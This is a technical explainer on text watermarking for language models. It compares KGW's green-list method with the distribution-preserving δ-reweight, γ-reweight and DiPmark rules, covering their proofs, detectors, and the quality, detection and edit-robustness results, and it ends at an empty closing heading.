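# Unbiased and DiPmark watermarks: distribution-preserving alternatives to the KGW text watermark

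## KGW's green and red lists and their cost in quality

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers do not notice it, but a detector with the right secret key can find it, which lets a provider show that a passage probably came from its model. The best-known design comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, University of Maryland, January 2023). Its intended uses included catching machine-written coursework and keeping synthetic text out of future training data. Later work calls the method KGW, after Kirchenbauer, Geiping and their co-author Wen.

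KGW favours a secret part of the vocabulary, which changes from word to word, and this alters what the model writes. *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead introduced rules that leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added a related rule called DiPmark. KGW remains the usual point of comparison, and *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the most prominent schemes.

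### How KGW marks a text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, so that token k with logit l(k) gets p(k) = exp(l(k)) / Σ exp(l(i)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The server then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is why the same prompt usually yields a different answer each time.

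KGW intervenes between the logits and the draw, so the model needs no retraining. For each new token the software does the following:

1. It takes the last few tokens of the text, the context window, and hashes them together with a secret key. A hash function returns a number that looks random, yet the same input always gives the same number.
2. With this number as a seed, a random number generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
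3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
4. It applies softmax to the altered logits and draws the next token.

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its weight by e^δ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. At δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a cruder variant that never allows a red token. It fails when the text leaves little choice of next token. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but with half the vocabulary on the red list, the rule would forbid it half the time. The soft red list, which uses δ, mostly lets such a token through because its logit is far above all others even without the bonus. The simplest form of the method uses no secret key and hashes only the previous token, so anyone with the code can check a text. In the keyed form, a longer context window makes the lists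 harder for outsiders to reconstruct, but editing a single word then scrambles the lists at every position whose window contains it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a window of two or three tokens.

The detector needs the key and the text, and neither the model nor the prompt. It recomputes the green list at each position and counts how many of the T tokens are green. A writer who does not know the key should hit the green list with probability γ each time, which gives γT green tokens on average. The test statistic measures the surplus in standard deviations:

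z = (number of green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = ½, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7, and z passes 4 at roughly 128. Chance alone produces a surplus that large about three times in 100,000. In a demonstration with γ = ¼, a watermarked passage of 36 tokens contained 28 green ones, compared with an expected 9. The reported probability of this happening by chance is 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

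These probabilities assume that the colours at different positions are independent, but repetition breaks this assumption. A given pair of words always gets the same colour, so a human author who keeps repeating a green pair will produce a surplus of green words without any watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues advise counting each repeated phrase only once.

Three measures describe how well a detector works. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked texts it flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts it flags. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every threshold; it equals 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

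A detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that matter in practice. *BiMarker* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student wrongly accused of cheating because of a false positive. Many papers therefore fix the false positive rate and report how many watermarked texts the detector finds at that rate. Gloaguen and colleagues use a rate of 1 percent, which would still wrongly flag about ten of every thousand honest essays.

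### What δ does to the probabilities

Wu and colleagues show the bias of KGW with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The model gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01, and the key is equally likely to make either one green. At δ = 2, KGW multiplies the green token's probability by e² ≈ 7.39 and then rescales both probabilities to sum to 1. If A is green, its probability rises to 0.9986. If B is green, A's probability falls to 0.9305. Averaged over the two cases, A's probability is about 0.965 and B's is about 0.035, so B now appears about once in 28 draws instead of once in 100.

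This happens because a token at 0.99 can gain almost nothing when it is green but can lose a lot when it is red. If A and B had started at 0.5 each, the green one would get 0.88 and the red one 0.12, and the average would still be 0.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the same pattern in terms of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They say the watermark leaves perplexity unchanged when all tokens are equally likely or only one is possible, and affects it in between.

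The table works out the example for several values of δ. Its last column gives the share of watermarked texts detected in the original experiments. Those experiments used γ = ½ and a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which generated about 500 news-style continuations of 200 tokens for each setting.

| δ | Average probability of A (0.99 in the model) | Chance that the drawn token is green, A at 0.99 | Chance that the drawn token is green, A and B at 0.5 each | Texts caught by Kirchenbauer and colleagues at z > 4 |
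|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 50% | 50% | no watermark |
| 1 | 0.985 | 51% | 73% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 0.965 | 53% | 88% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 0.700 | 80% | 99% | 99.6% |

Raising δ increases both signal and distortion, because both come from the factor e^δ. The detector tests for a surplus of green tokens, which KGW creates by moving probability from red tokens to green ones. Raising δ from 1 to 2 catches over a fifth more of the texts. Raising it further to 5 adds only about one percentage point, while in the two-token example, token A, the nearly certain choice, loses 30 percent of the draws.

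Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, give formulas for the trade-off. If green tokens hold a share γ of the model's probability, KGW raises that share to γ′ = γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1)). They measure the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and obtain δγ′ − ln(1 + γ(e^δ − 1)) per token. The divergence strictly increases with δ. For γ = ½, it is 0.11 at δ = 1, 0.33 at δ = 2 and 0.65 at δ = 5, with an upper limit of 0.69.

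The formulas somewhat overestimate the signal because they assume that the model spreads its probability over many tokens. At δ = 2, they predict 88 percent green tokens, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted 159.5 out of 200, or 80 percent. Hu and colleagues later measured how much the distortion harms actual translations and summaries.

### Unbiased on average, changed under every key

The divergence used by Wang and colleagues compares the model's distribution with the watermarked distribution for a single green list. By this measure, KGW causes distortion even with two equally likely tokens, where the average over green lists matches the model exactly. Distortion under a fixed key therefore differs from distortion on average over keys, and Gloaguen and colleagues build their framework on this distinction. They prove that KGW makes the best possible use of a given amount of fixed-key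 distortion, as measured by this divergence. However, KGW has no mechanism for controlling the average distortion over keys.

A reweighting function R uses a pseudorandom code E, produced from the key and the context window, to turn the model's next-token distribution P into a watermarked distribution R_E(P). Hu and colleagues call R unbiased if the average of R_E(P) over all codes E equals P, for every P. Other papers call this property "distribution-preserving" or "distortion-free". Hu and colleagues prove that both the hard and the soft red list are biased, and the two-token example shows why the soft one is.

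Their simplest example of a rule that passes is a service that sends one random bit. The key is also a random bit, and the watermarked service always sends the key. A user who doesn't know the key receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, as from the unmarked service, while someone who knows the key can predict the bit. Each key gives one bit a probability of 1, but averaged over the two keys, both bits have a probability of 1/2.

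An unbiased watermark still changes the distribution under each fixed key, and the key holder detects that change. If the probabilities stayed the same under every key, the key would be useless for detection. When the key is chosen at random, any score for a single output, such as a translation grade, has the same expected value with the watermark as without it. This guarantee does not cover repeated outputs under one key, so a user who asks the toy service for ten bits under one key still gets ten identical ones. Longer texts need a fresh code at each step, and researchers have disputed since 2024 how far the guarantee then holds.

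The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a distribution-preserving watermark before Hu and colleagues did, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022). The watermark, developed while he was on leave at OpenAI, replaces the random draw with a pseudorandom one. The scheme, now known as Gumbel-max, gives every token v a keyed number R(v) between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest R(v)^(1/p(v)). Token v is then picked with probability exactly p(v), as Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TextSeal*.

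### Why a watermark needs entropy

All these schemes depend on the model's freedom to choose between tokens. Entropy measures that freedom, and is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", the only sensible next word is "dog". A person and a machine will both write it, so whether "dog" is green doesn't help identify who wrote the sentence.

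Kirchenbauer and colleagues quantify this with what they call spike entropy, S = Σ p(k) / (1 + z·p(k)), where z is a constant that depends on γ and δ and is unrelated to the test statistic. S is small when one token has most of the probability. A watermarked text of T tokens has at least γ′TS green tokens on average, with γ′ as above. If every token is forced, this bound equals γT, the average number in unmarked text. In the experiments S averaged 0.807, which puts the bound at about 142 green tokens out of 200.

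At δ = 2 the detector missed 1.6 percent of the 500 watermarked outputs, all of them among the 125 with the lowest spike entropy, which fits the theory. Typically, the model had reproduced memorised human writing almost word for word. One such sports report had a z-score of −1.13, meaning it had slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance.

Watermarks that preserve the distribution still need entropy in the text. For Gumbel-max, Sander and colleagues give a detection score that averages T on unmarked text of T tokens and at least T + 0.64H on marked text, where H is the entropy of the output, so the guaranteed increase is zero when H is zero. Aaronson makes the same point in a reply to a reader in *Theory and AI Alignment*, writing that there is nowhere to embed a watermark without entropy in the distribution over good answers.

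Theorists have since reduced the entropy required. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) studies watermarks that no efficient test can detect without the key. Earlier schemes of this kind that also survive edits to a constant fraction of the tokens generally needed an entropy per token that grows with the size of the vocabulary. The paper's scheme withstands random substitutions and needs only one bit of entropy per token in a constant fraction of the tokens of a sufficiently long stretch, though a token with only one possible value still cannot carry any part of the code.

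When one token is almost certain, KGW can raise the chance of a green token much more than an unbiased rule can. If token A has probability 0.99 and token B has probability 0.01, KGW with δ = 5 produces a green token 80 percent of the time, but it also writes B 30 percent of the time. An unbiased rule must keep B's average probability at 0.01. At most, it can give B a probability of 0.02 when B is green and zero when B is red, which produces a green token 51 percent of the time.

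## Unbiased reweighting by Hu et al. and DiPmark, 2023 to 2024

With KGW, a provider who wants a stronger signal must raise δ and accept worse text. Hu and colleagues argue against what they call the "prevailing belief" that every watermark faces this trade-off. They submitted their paper in May 2023, four months after KGW appeared, and the International Conference on Learning Representations made it a spotlight paper in 2024.

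Hu et al. argue that if no user can find a watermark without the key, it cannot have lowered the quality of the output. If a watermark made translations worse, for example, a user could grade them and infer from the low grades that the provider was using one. The formal requirement is weaker than complete secrecy. An unbiased watermark keeps the expected score of a single output unchanged, and Hu et al. point out that this holds even if a user could expose the watermark by sending many requests.

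### Two rules for drawing one token

Hu and colleagues propose two unbiased rules, δ-reweight and γ-reweight. These names are unrelated to the δ and γ of KGW. Both rules place the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each token a segment as long as its probability. For example, if the model gives token A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, and the tokens are placed in that order, A occupies 0 to 0.5, B 0.5 to 0.8 and C 0.8 to 1. Ordinary sampling is equivalent to picking a random point on the line and writing the token there.

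δ-reweight replaces the random point with a pseudorandom number E between 0 and 1, which the software computes from the secret key and the context window. If E is 0.62, the next token is B. Under this code B has probability 1 and the other tokens have probability 0, which mathematicians call a delta distribution. The rule is unbiased because E is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line when the key is random, so it lands in B's segment 30 percent of the time.

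Statisticians call this technique inverse transform sampling. Hu and colleagues give a second version, in which each token gets a pseudorandom number from a Gumbel distribution. The software adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This is Aaronson's Gumbel-max scheme in another notation. His scheme picks the token with the largest R(v)^(1/p(v)), which is also the token with the largest ln p(v) − ln(−ln R(v)), and −ln(−ln R(v)) has a Gumbel distribution.

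δ-reweight leaves nothing to chance once the code is known. The same key, context window and probabilities always produce the same token. γ-reweight keeps part of the randomness:

1. The code shuffles the whole vocabulary into a random order.
2. The software lays the tokens along the line in that order.
3. It discards the left half of the line and doubles the probability in the right half.
4. It draws the next token at random from the new probabilities.

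If F(i) is the total probability of the first i tokens in the shuffled order, the new total is F′(i) = max(2F(i) − 1, 0), and the i-th token's new probability is F′(i) − F′(i − 1). A token whose segment crosses the midpoint loses only the part to the left of the midpoint.

In the example, the order A, B, C puts A exactly on the discarded half. A's probability drops to 0, while B's doubles to 0.6 and C's to 0.4. In the reverse order, C and B fill the discarded half, so A gets a probability of 1. Averaged over these two orders, A has 0.5, B has 0.3 and C has 0.2, as in the original model.

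### DiPmark's adjustable rule

In *DiPmark* (2023 preprint, published 2024), Wu, Hu and colleagues generalised γ-reweight to a family of rules with a parameter α. They also wanted a detector that, like KGW's, needs only the key and the text. Hu and colleagues' main detector also needs the model's probabilities.

DiPmark shuffles the tokens in the same way but divides the line into three zones. For α up to 0.5, it removes the probability between 0 and α, leaves the middle untouched and doubles the probability between 1 − α and 1. The amount removed equals the amount added, so the total stays at 1. A running total of s becomes max(s − α, 0) + max(s − (1 − α), 0). The rule changes nothing at α = 0 and is the same as γ-reweight at α = 0.5, where the middle zone disappears.

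Wu and colleagues derive the rule by mixing two simpler ones. The first removes everything up to α and scales up the rest so that it sums to 1, and the second does the same with 1 − α. Neither is unbiased on its own unless α = 0.5. In the earlier two-token model, where B has a probability of 0.01, setting α = 0.4 gives B an average probability of 0.0083 under the first rule and 0.0125 under the second. Mixing the rules with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives exactly 0.01.

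The table lists all six orders of the three-token example, with each order followed by its reverse.

| Shuffled order | New probabilities of A, B and C at α = 0.5 | New probabilities of A, B and C at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| C, B, A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 |
| A, C, B | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 |
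| C, A, B | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

### The proof by reversal

The reweighted probabilities under each order and its reverse already average to the original probabilities, and Wu and colleagues prove that this holds for any vocabulary. Reversing the order mirrors the line, moving each point s to 1 − s, so a token's segment from a to b becomes the segment from 1 − b to 1 − a.

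DiPmark multiplies the probability at each point by 0 in the removed zone, 1 in the middle zone and 2 in the doubled zone. Reversing the token order moves points in the removed zone to the doubled zone and vice versa, while points in the middle zone stay there. The two multipliers therefore always add up to 2, so a token with probability p still has probability p on average across the two orders. Every order pairs with its reverse, and a random shuffle is equally likely to produce either, so the average over all orders is also p.

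KGW lacks this balance because it rescales the probabilities after favouring the green list. In the earlier two-token example with δ = 2, A's two multipliers add up to 1.95 and B's to about 7.1. DiPmark cuts the line at a fixed amount of probability and needs no rescaling.

The proof works for any multipliers that add up to 2 at mirrored points. In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a different set, multiplying the left half of the line by 2β and the right half by 2(1 − β), with β between 0 and 0.5.

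α controls how far the probabilities move under a single code. Wu, Chen and colleagues measure this by the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For δ-reweight, they show that its average is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, or 0.62 in the three-token example. From the table, the average is 0.43 for γ-reweight and 0.37 for DiPmark at α = 0.4. A smaller shift leaves less for a detector to find. A trade-off therefore remains between the strength of the signal and the distortion under one code, but none of these settings changes the average over codes.

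The effect on the text also depends on how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, γ-reweight always picks the one that comes last in the shuffle. If the detector counts the second half of the shuffled list as green, every token would be green, compared with 88 percent for KGW at δ = 2. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, 51 percent would be green, which is the maximum for any unbiased rule in this case.

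### Independent codes for a whole text

The proof by reversal shows that the watermark is unbiased for one token, which this field calls single-token or step-wise unbiasedness. Users receive whole texts, so unbiasedness over a whole text matters too. A watermark has single-text unbiasedness if, averaged over keys, every possible text has the same probability as in the unmarked model.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the codes at different steps are independent, the average of this product equals the product of the averages, and under an unbiased rule each average is the model's own probability. Hu and colleagues use this to prove that an unbiased rule with independent codes is unbiased for the whole text.

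If the codes for different tokens aren't independent, the distribution of the whole text can be badly wrong even though each token is unbiased. Suppose a model writes two random bits, so 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have a 25 percent probability. If γ-reweight uses the same code for both bits, the second bit always equals the first, and the model writes 00 half the time and 11 half the time. Each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. DiPmark at α = 0.4 reduces the error but doesn't remove it, with 00 and 11 each coming up 41 percent of the time and 01 and 10 each 9 percent.

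Hu and colleagues generate a new code at each step by hashing, as KGW does. Their experiments use a context window of five tokens, a random 1,024-bit key and SHA-256. They prove that there is an ideal function that gives independent codes for different windows. SHA-256 only approximates this function, so in practice the guarantee depends on its output being indistinguishable from true random numbers.

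Identical windows still produce identical codes, so the software keeps a context history, a record of the windows it has already used. It checks this record before generating each token. If the current window is new, the software records it, computes the code and applies the reweighting rule. If the window is already there, it draws the token from the model's original probabilities. DiPmark's algorithm does the same. Tokens that follow a repeated window carry no watermark, but ordinary prose has few of them because a run of five tokens seldom recurs.

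Hu and colleagues expect that leaving out the context history would do little harm to most tasks, but they describe prompts that would make the omission noticeable. A user could ask for a sequence of random bits with five dots between every two digits. If each dot is one token, the window before every digit after the first consists of the same five dots. Without a history, a model using a rule such as δ-reweight would then keep producing the same digit. With a history, the software applies the watermark the first time the window contains those five dots and samples all later digits without it.

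Other research groups avoided repeated codes in other ways in 2023. Christ and colleagues derived the code from the token's position in the text, and Kuditipudi and colleagues worked through a fixed list of keys from a random starting point. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that all these methods achieve single-text unbiasedness, because none uses a code twice within one text. Generating multiple texts under one key raises a separate problem. Hu and colleagues cleared the history before each new batch of texts in their experiments, so codes could repeat across batches.

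The reweighting rules also need a random draw to replace. Hu and colleagues note that this makes them hard to combine with beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring continuations instead of sampling.

### Quality tests on summaries and translations

Hu and colleagues tested the rules on two tasks. BART-large (400 million parameters) summarised 11,490 news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, and MBart, a related multilingual model, translated 1,999 English sentences into Romanian. For comparison, they ran KGW with half the vocabulary green. They measured the perplexity of the summaries, where lower is better, and the BLEU score of the translations, which measures overlap with a human translation. Wu and colleagues tested DiPmark the same way.

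Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, later ran a similar comparison with 1,000 prompts. Their baseline scores differ from those of 2023, so scores in the table are best compared within each column. Each cell gives summary perplexity followed by translation BLEU.

| Method | Reweighting test, 2023 | DiPmark test, 2023 | Repeat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
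| No watermark | 5.02 / 21.8 | 5.02 / 21.8 | 6.39 / 20.2 |
| δ-reweight | 5.02 / 21.7 | 5.02 / 21.8 | not tested |
| γ-reweight (DiPmark at α = 0.5) | 5.02 / 21.8 | 5.01 / 21.8 | 6.49 / 20.6 |
| DiPmark at α = 0.4 | not tested | 5.00 / 21.9 | 6.53 / 20.5 |
| KGW at δ = 0.5 | not tested | not tested | 6.52 / 20.6 |
| KGW at δ = 1 | 5.31 / 21.0 | 5.31 / 21.2 | 6.85 / 19.9 |
| KGW at δ = 2 | 6.25 / 19.5 | 6.24 / 19.4 | 8.37 / 17.9 |

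In the first test, KGW at δ = 2 raised perplexity by 24 percent and lowered BLEU by 2.3 points. Both unbiased rules stayed within the reported error of the unmarked model, about 0.02 for perplexity and 0.3 for BLEU. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, two other measures of similarity to human references, showed the same pattern for the summaries. Hu and colleagues also found that the spread of scores across texts was stable, so the equal averages do not result from better outputs offsetting worse ones.

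Wu and colleagues found no loss of quality at any of the five values of α they tried, from 0.3 to 0.5. BLEU ranged from 21.8 to 22.1 and perplexity from 4.998 to 5.024. The small improvements over the unmarked model are probably noise, because an unbiased rule should not change expected quality.

These experiments mainly check that the software matches the theorems. The proofs already guarantee equal expected scores for ideal codes, and Wu and colleagues present their test as support for a property they have proved. Each article has new context windows and therefore new codes, so averaging over thousands of articles substitutes for averaging over many keys.

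The 2025 repeat also found damage from KGW at δ = 2, but the differences between weaker watermarks were less clear. KGW at δ = 0.5 had about the same perplexity and BLEU as γ-reweight and DiPmark at α = 0.4. On ROUGE-1, γ-reweight scored 0.3749 and KGW at δ = 1 scored 0.3751, both slightly below the unmarked 0.3807. With 1,000 prompts, a mild bias is hard to tell from chance. The practical benefit of an unbiased rule is therefore clearest in comparison with stronger KGW settings.

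The three tests agree, but they are also not fully independent, because Yihan Wu and Heng Huang of the University of Maryland co-authored all three papers. The DiPmark preprint's four authors had all worked on the paper by Hu and colleagues.

The 2023 quality tests used small models for summarisation and translation, which leave a model less freedom than open-ended writing. Wu and colleagues also measured perplexity on longer free text from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. It was 3.14 to 3.17 with DiPmark, 3.38 with KGW at δ = 1 and 3.92 with KGW at δ = 2, but they list no value for unmarked text for comparison. The scores in the table come from one output per prompt, so they test single-text unbiasedness but not whether repeated answers to the same prompt are too similar.

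## Detectability and robustness against KGW, from the first tests to 2026

Hu and colleagues use the language model and, ideally, the original prompt to detect the shift that a particular key produces. DiPmark's detector needs neither, but each token gives it less evidence.

### The likelihood-ratio detector of Hu et al.

The detector runs the text through the model again to get each token's probability without the watermark, P, and with the watermark under the secret key, Q. It scores each token as ln(Q/P) and adds up the scores. If both probabilities are exact, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test catches more watermarked texts at the same false positive rate.

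γ-reweight can at most double a token's probability, so a token scores at most ln 2, or 0.69. δ-reweight raises the chosen token's probability to 1, so a token that had a probability of 0.3 scores ln(1/0.3), or 1.2. Hu and colleagues prove that text from the unmarked model reaches a total of t with a probability of at most e^(−t). A threshold of ln 100, about 4.6, therefore keeps the false positive rate below 1 percent at any text length.

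This simple score fails when someone edits the text, because a single replacement token with Q = 0 scores minus infinity and the whole text then counts as unmarked. Hu and colleagues use a "maximin" variant instead. It allows the real distribution to differ from Q by a total variation distance of up to d at each token, and maximizes the average score in the worst such case. The solution is the same log ratio with a floor and a ceiling, so a replacement token lowers the total score by only a limited amount.

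The best d depends on how much the text has been edited, which is unknown at detection time, so the detector tries 11 values from 0 to 1 and keeps the highest total. Trying 11 values can make a false alarm up to 11 times as likely, so the threshold for a 1 percent false-alarm rate rises by ln 11, to about 7.

The table shows the mean score per token for the news summaries and how many tokens an average text would need to reach a total score of 7.

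| What the detector has | δ-reweight: score (tokens needed) | γ-reweight: score (tokens needed) |
|---|---|---|
| The right model, settings and article | 0.878 (8) | 0.221 (32) |
| Temperature of 1.5 instead of 1.0 | 0.036 (about 190) | 0.166 (42) |
| A related model instead of the right one | 0.041 (about 170) | 0.091 (77) |
| No article | 0.011 (about 650) | 0.024 (about 290) |

With full information, δ-reweight gives a stronger signal than γ-reweight, but it is more sensitive to errors. It puts all the probability on one token, and a small error in the estimated probabilities can lead the detector to predict a different one. γ-reweight loses its signal more gradually. When the detector doesn't have the article, both rules need far more text than a news summary contains. This case is more realistic, because a provider checking an essay found online will rarely have the prompt.

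Hu and colleagues also tested a score that does not need the model, using the Gumbel version of δ-reweight. It averaged 0.078 per token on summaries, better than the model-based score computed without the article. On translations, where the next token is more predictable, it averaged −0.104 and could not detect the watermark.

### DiPmark's green-token count

DiPmark moves probability towards the end of the shuffled vocabulary. Wu and colleagues therefore call the first part of the shuffled list red and the rest green. In their notation γ is the red share, whereas in KGW it is the green share, but the usual setting of ½ makes them equal. The detector rebuilds each shuffle from the key and the context window, counts the green tokens G among n tokens, and computes the surplus

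Φ = G/n − (1 − γ).

On one graphics card, this took 90 seconds for 1,000 texts, compared with 412 seconds for Hu et al.'s detector.

KGW converts a similar count into a z-score and estimates the false positive rate from the normal distribution. Wu and colleagues object that this approximation can understate the rate, so they use an upper bound instead. For unmarked text with independent colours, the probability that Φ reaches t is at most exp(−n·KL(1 − γ + t ‖ 1 − γ)), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins with these probabilities of heads. At γ = ½, a threshold of Φ = 1.517/√n guarantees a false positive rate of at most 1 percent. A text of 260 tokens then needs at least 155 green tokens to be flagged.

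Wu and colleagues give the example of a text with 57 green tokens out of 100. The z-test gives a probability of 0.08 and the bound gives 0.37, so at a 10 percent threshold only the z-test would flag the text. The exact binomial probability is about 0.097, which is also below the threshold. The z-test slightly underestimates the probability, as Wu and colleagues say, but gives the correct result in this example. The bound does not underestimate it, but is almost four times too high.

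They also ran both tests on 500 unmarked texts of 260 tokens. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1 percent, the z-test flagged 12 texts and the bound flagged 4. The normal approximation explains little of the excess, because the exact binomial distribution predicts about five false positives at the z-test's threshold and fewer than one at the bound's. Repeated phrases are a more likely cause, because they break the assumption that colours are independent. The bound also assumes independence, but it is loose enough that its false-positive rate still stayed below 1 percent.

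### How many edits the detector can withstand

Replacing one token can turn that token red, and it also changes the shuffles for the next a tokens, where a is the length of the context window. In the worst case, one edit therefore removes a + 1 green tokens. Insertions also lengthen the text and dilute the remaining surplus. From this, Wu and colleagues derive a certified radius, the share of tokens that anyone can change in any way without escaping detection:

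ε₀ = (Φ − z) / (2 + a − γ + z)

Here z is the detection threshold for Φ, not KGW's z-score. Suppose that γ = ½, z = 0.094, and 195 of 260 tokens are green, so Φ = 0.25. With a one-token window, the radius is 6 percent (0.156/2.594), or 15 tokens. With the five-token window used by Hu and colleagues, it falls to 2.4 percent, or 6 tokens.

Random edits do much less damage than this worst case. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, the later paper by Wu and colleagues, estimates the average loss per edit as (g − ½)(a + 1) green tokens, where g is the green share in the watermarked text. In the example with a one-token window, the average loss is half a green token per edit, compared with two in the worst case.

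### DiPmark's own comparison with KGW

Wu and colleagues tested detection on about 500 watermarked texts of roughly 260 tokens, generated with LLaMA-2, and applied DiPmark's bound to KGW as well. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 percent, they detected 97.9 percent of the DiPmark texts at α = 0.45, compared with 97.2 percent of the KGW texts at δ = 1.5 and 99.8 percent at δ = 2.

They also applied DiPmark to GPT-4, whose interface revealed the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. They treated all other tokens as impossible and generated 100 pieces of fiction, each 200 tokens long. The detector found the watermark in 97 of them.

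In the edit test, Wu and colleagues used a one-token window and changed tokens at random. With 20 percent of the tokens changed, the AUC was 0.95 for both DiPmark and KGW and 0.84 for Hu et al.'s method. At 30 percent, it was 0.81 for DiPmark and 0.80 for KGW. Wu and colleagues conclude that DiPmark at α = 0.45 is about as detectable and robust as KGW at δ = 1.5, but they don't give a δ value with the edit results.

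### Weaker results on newer models

DiPmark trailed KGW by a wider margin in two tests from 2025, both of which used a two-token context window. *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stronger unbiased scheme, MCmark, and again used LLaMA-2. UWbench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in September 2025, covers three newer models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Mistral and Phi-3.5), several writing and question-answering datasets, and texts of about 500 tokens.

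The table gives the share of watermarked texts detected at a false positive rate of 1 percent. In the last column, random tokens replaced 10 percent of each text. The numbers after MCmark are explained below.

| Scheme | MCmark test, LLaMA-2 | UWbench, three newer models | UWbench, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPmark at α = 0.4 | 87.7% | 74.1% | 21.2% |
| γ-reweight (DiPmark at α = 0.5) | 89.2% | 75.9% | 27.0% |
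| KGW at δ = 0.5 | 38.8% | 43.9% | 8.2% |
| KGW at δ = 1 | 86.9% | 79.0% | 38.8% |
| KGW at δ = 1.5 | 96.7% | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| KGW at δ = 2 | 99.3% | 96.6% | 91.7% |
| MCmark, 10 segments | not listed | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| MCmark, 20 segments | 99.0% | 95.5% | 86.3% |

DiPmark matched KGW at δ = 1.5 in the original test, but only KGW at δ = 1 in the MCmark test, and it fell slightly below that level in UWbench. The small difference in α between the tests cannot explain the decline, since even α = 0.5 reaches only 76 percent in UWbench. The newer models and different prompts probably leave less choice between tokens, which weakens an unbiased rule more than KGW. Neither paper reports the entropy of its texts, so this explanation is untested.

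The thresholds may also put DiPmark at a disadvantage. UWbench sets them analytically for each detector, and DiPmark's loose bound would require more evidence than a z-test at the same nominal rate. The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is only slightly lower for DiPmark at α = 0.4 (0.956) than for KGW at δ = 1 (0.962), though KGW at δ = 2 reaches 0.995.

The edit results seem to contradict each other more sharply. In the DiPmark paper, the AUC was 0.95 after 20 percent of the tokens were changed, but in UWbench the detection rate was 21 percent after changes to only 10 percent. Part of this discrepancy comes from the use of different measures. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 means catching only half of the marked texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

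Robustness also depends on the length of the context window, because a token keeps its watermark signal only if the token and its whole window are unchanged. When 20 percent of the tokens change at random, 64 percent of positions meet this condition with a one-token window and 51 percent with a two-token window.

These factors do not explain everything. Chen and colleagues and UWbench both tested DiPmark at α = 0.4 with two-token windows and the stricter false positive rate of 0.1 percent. After 10 percent replacement, detection fell from 79 to 58 percent in Chen and colleagues' test, but from 65 to 8 percent in UWbench. The exact loss from editing is therefore uncertain.

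Comparing DiPmark with KGW at δ = 2 also mixes robustness with initial strength. Both schemes count green tokens and lose them in the same way, so the one that starts with a larger surplus stays detectable longer. In UWbench, KGW at δ = 1 starts at about the same detection rate as γ-reweight and ends at 39 percent, against 27 percent for γ-reweight. This 12-point gap is far smaller than the one between 21 and 92 percent.

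### Comparison at equal quality

A fair comparison also has to hold quality constant. In UWbench's 2025 quality test, described earlier, KGW at δ = 0.5 and DiPmark at α = 0.4 had almost the same summary perplexity. The detectors caught 44 percent of the KGW texts and 74 percent of the DiPmark texts. After 10 percent replacement, the rates fell to 8 and 21 percent. DiPmark gives a stronger signal at the same quality, but neither scheme is dependable after such edits.

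KGW's detection rate overtakes DiPmark's at δ = 1, where the loss of quality is still small. At δ = 2, KGW detects 97 percent of texts, but the loss of quality is clear. The quality scores come from summaries by an older, smaller model and the detection rates from open-ended text by newer ones, so the comparison holds only if the same settings rank similarly on both.

### MCmark and other ways to strengthen the signal

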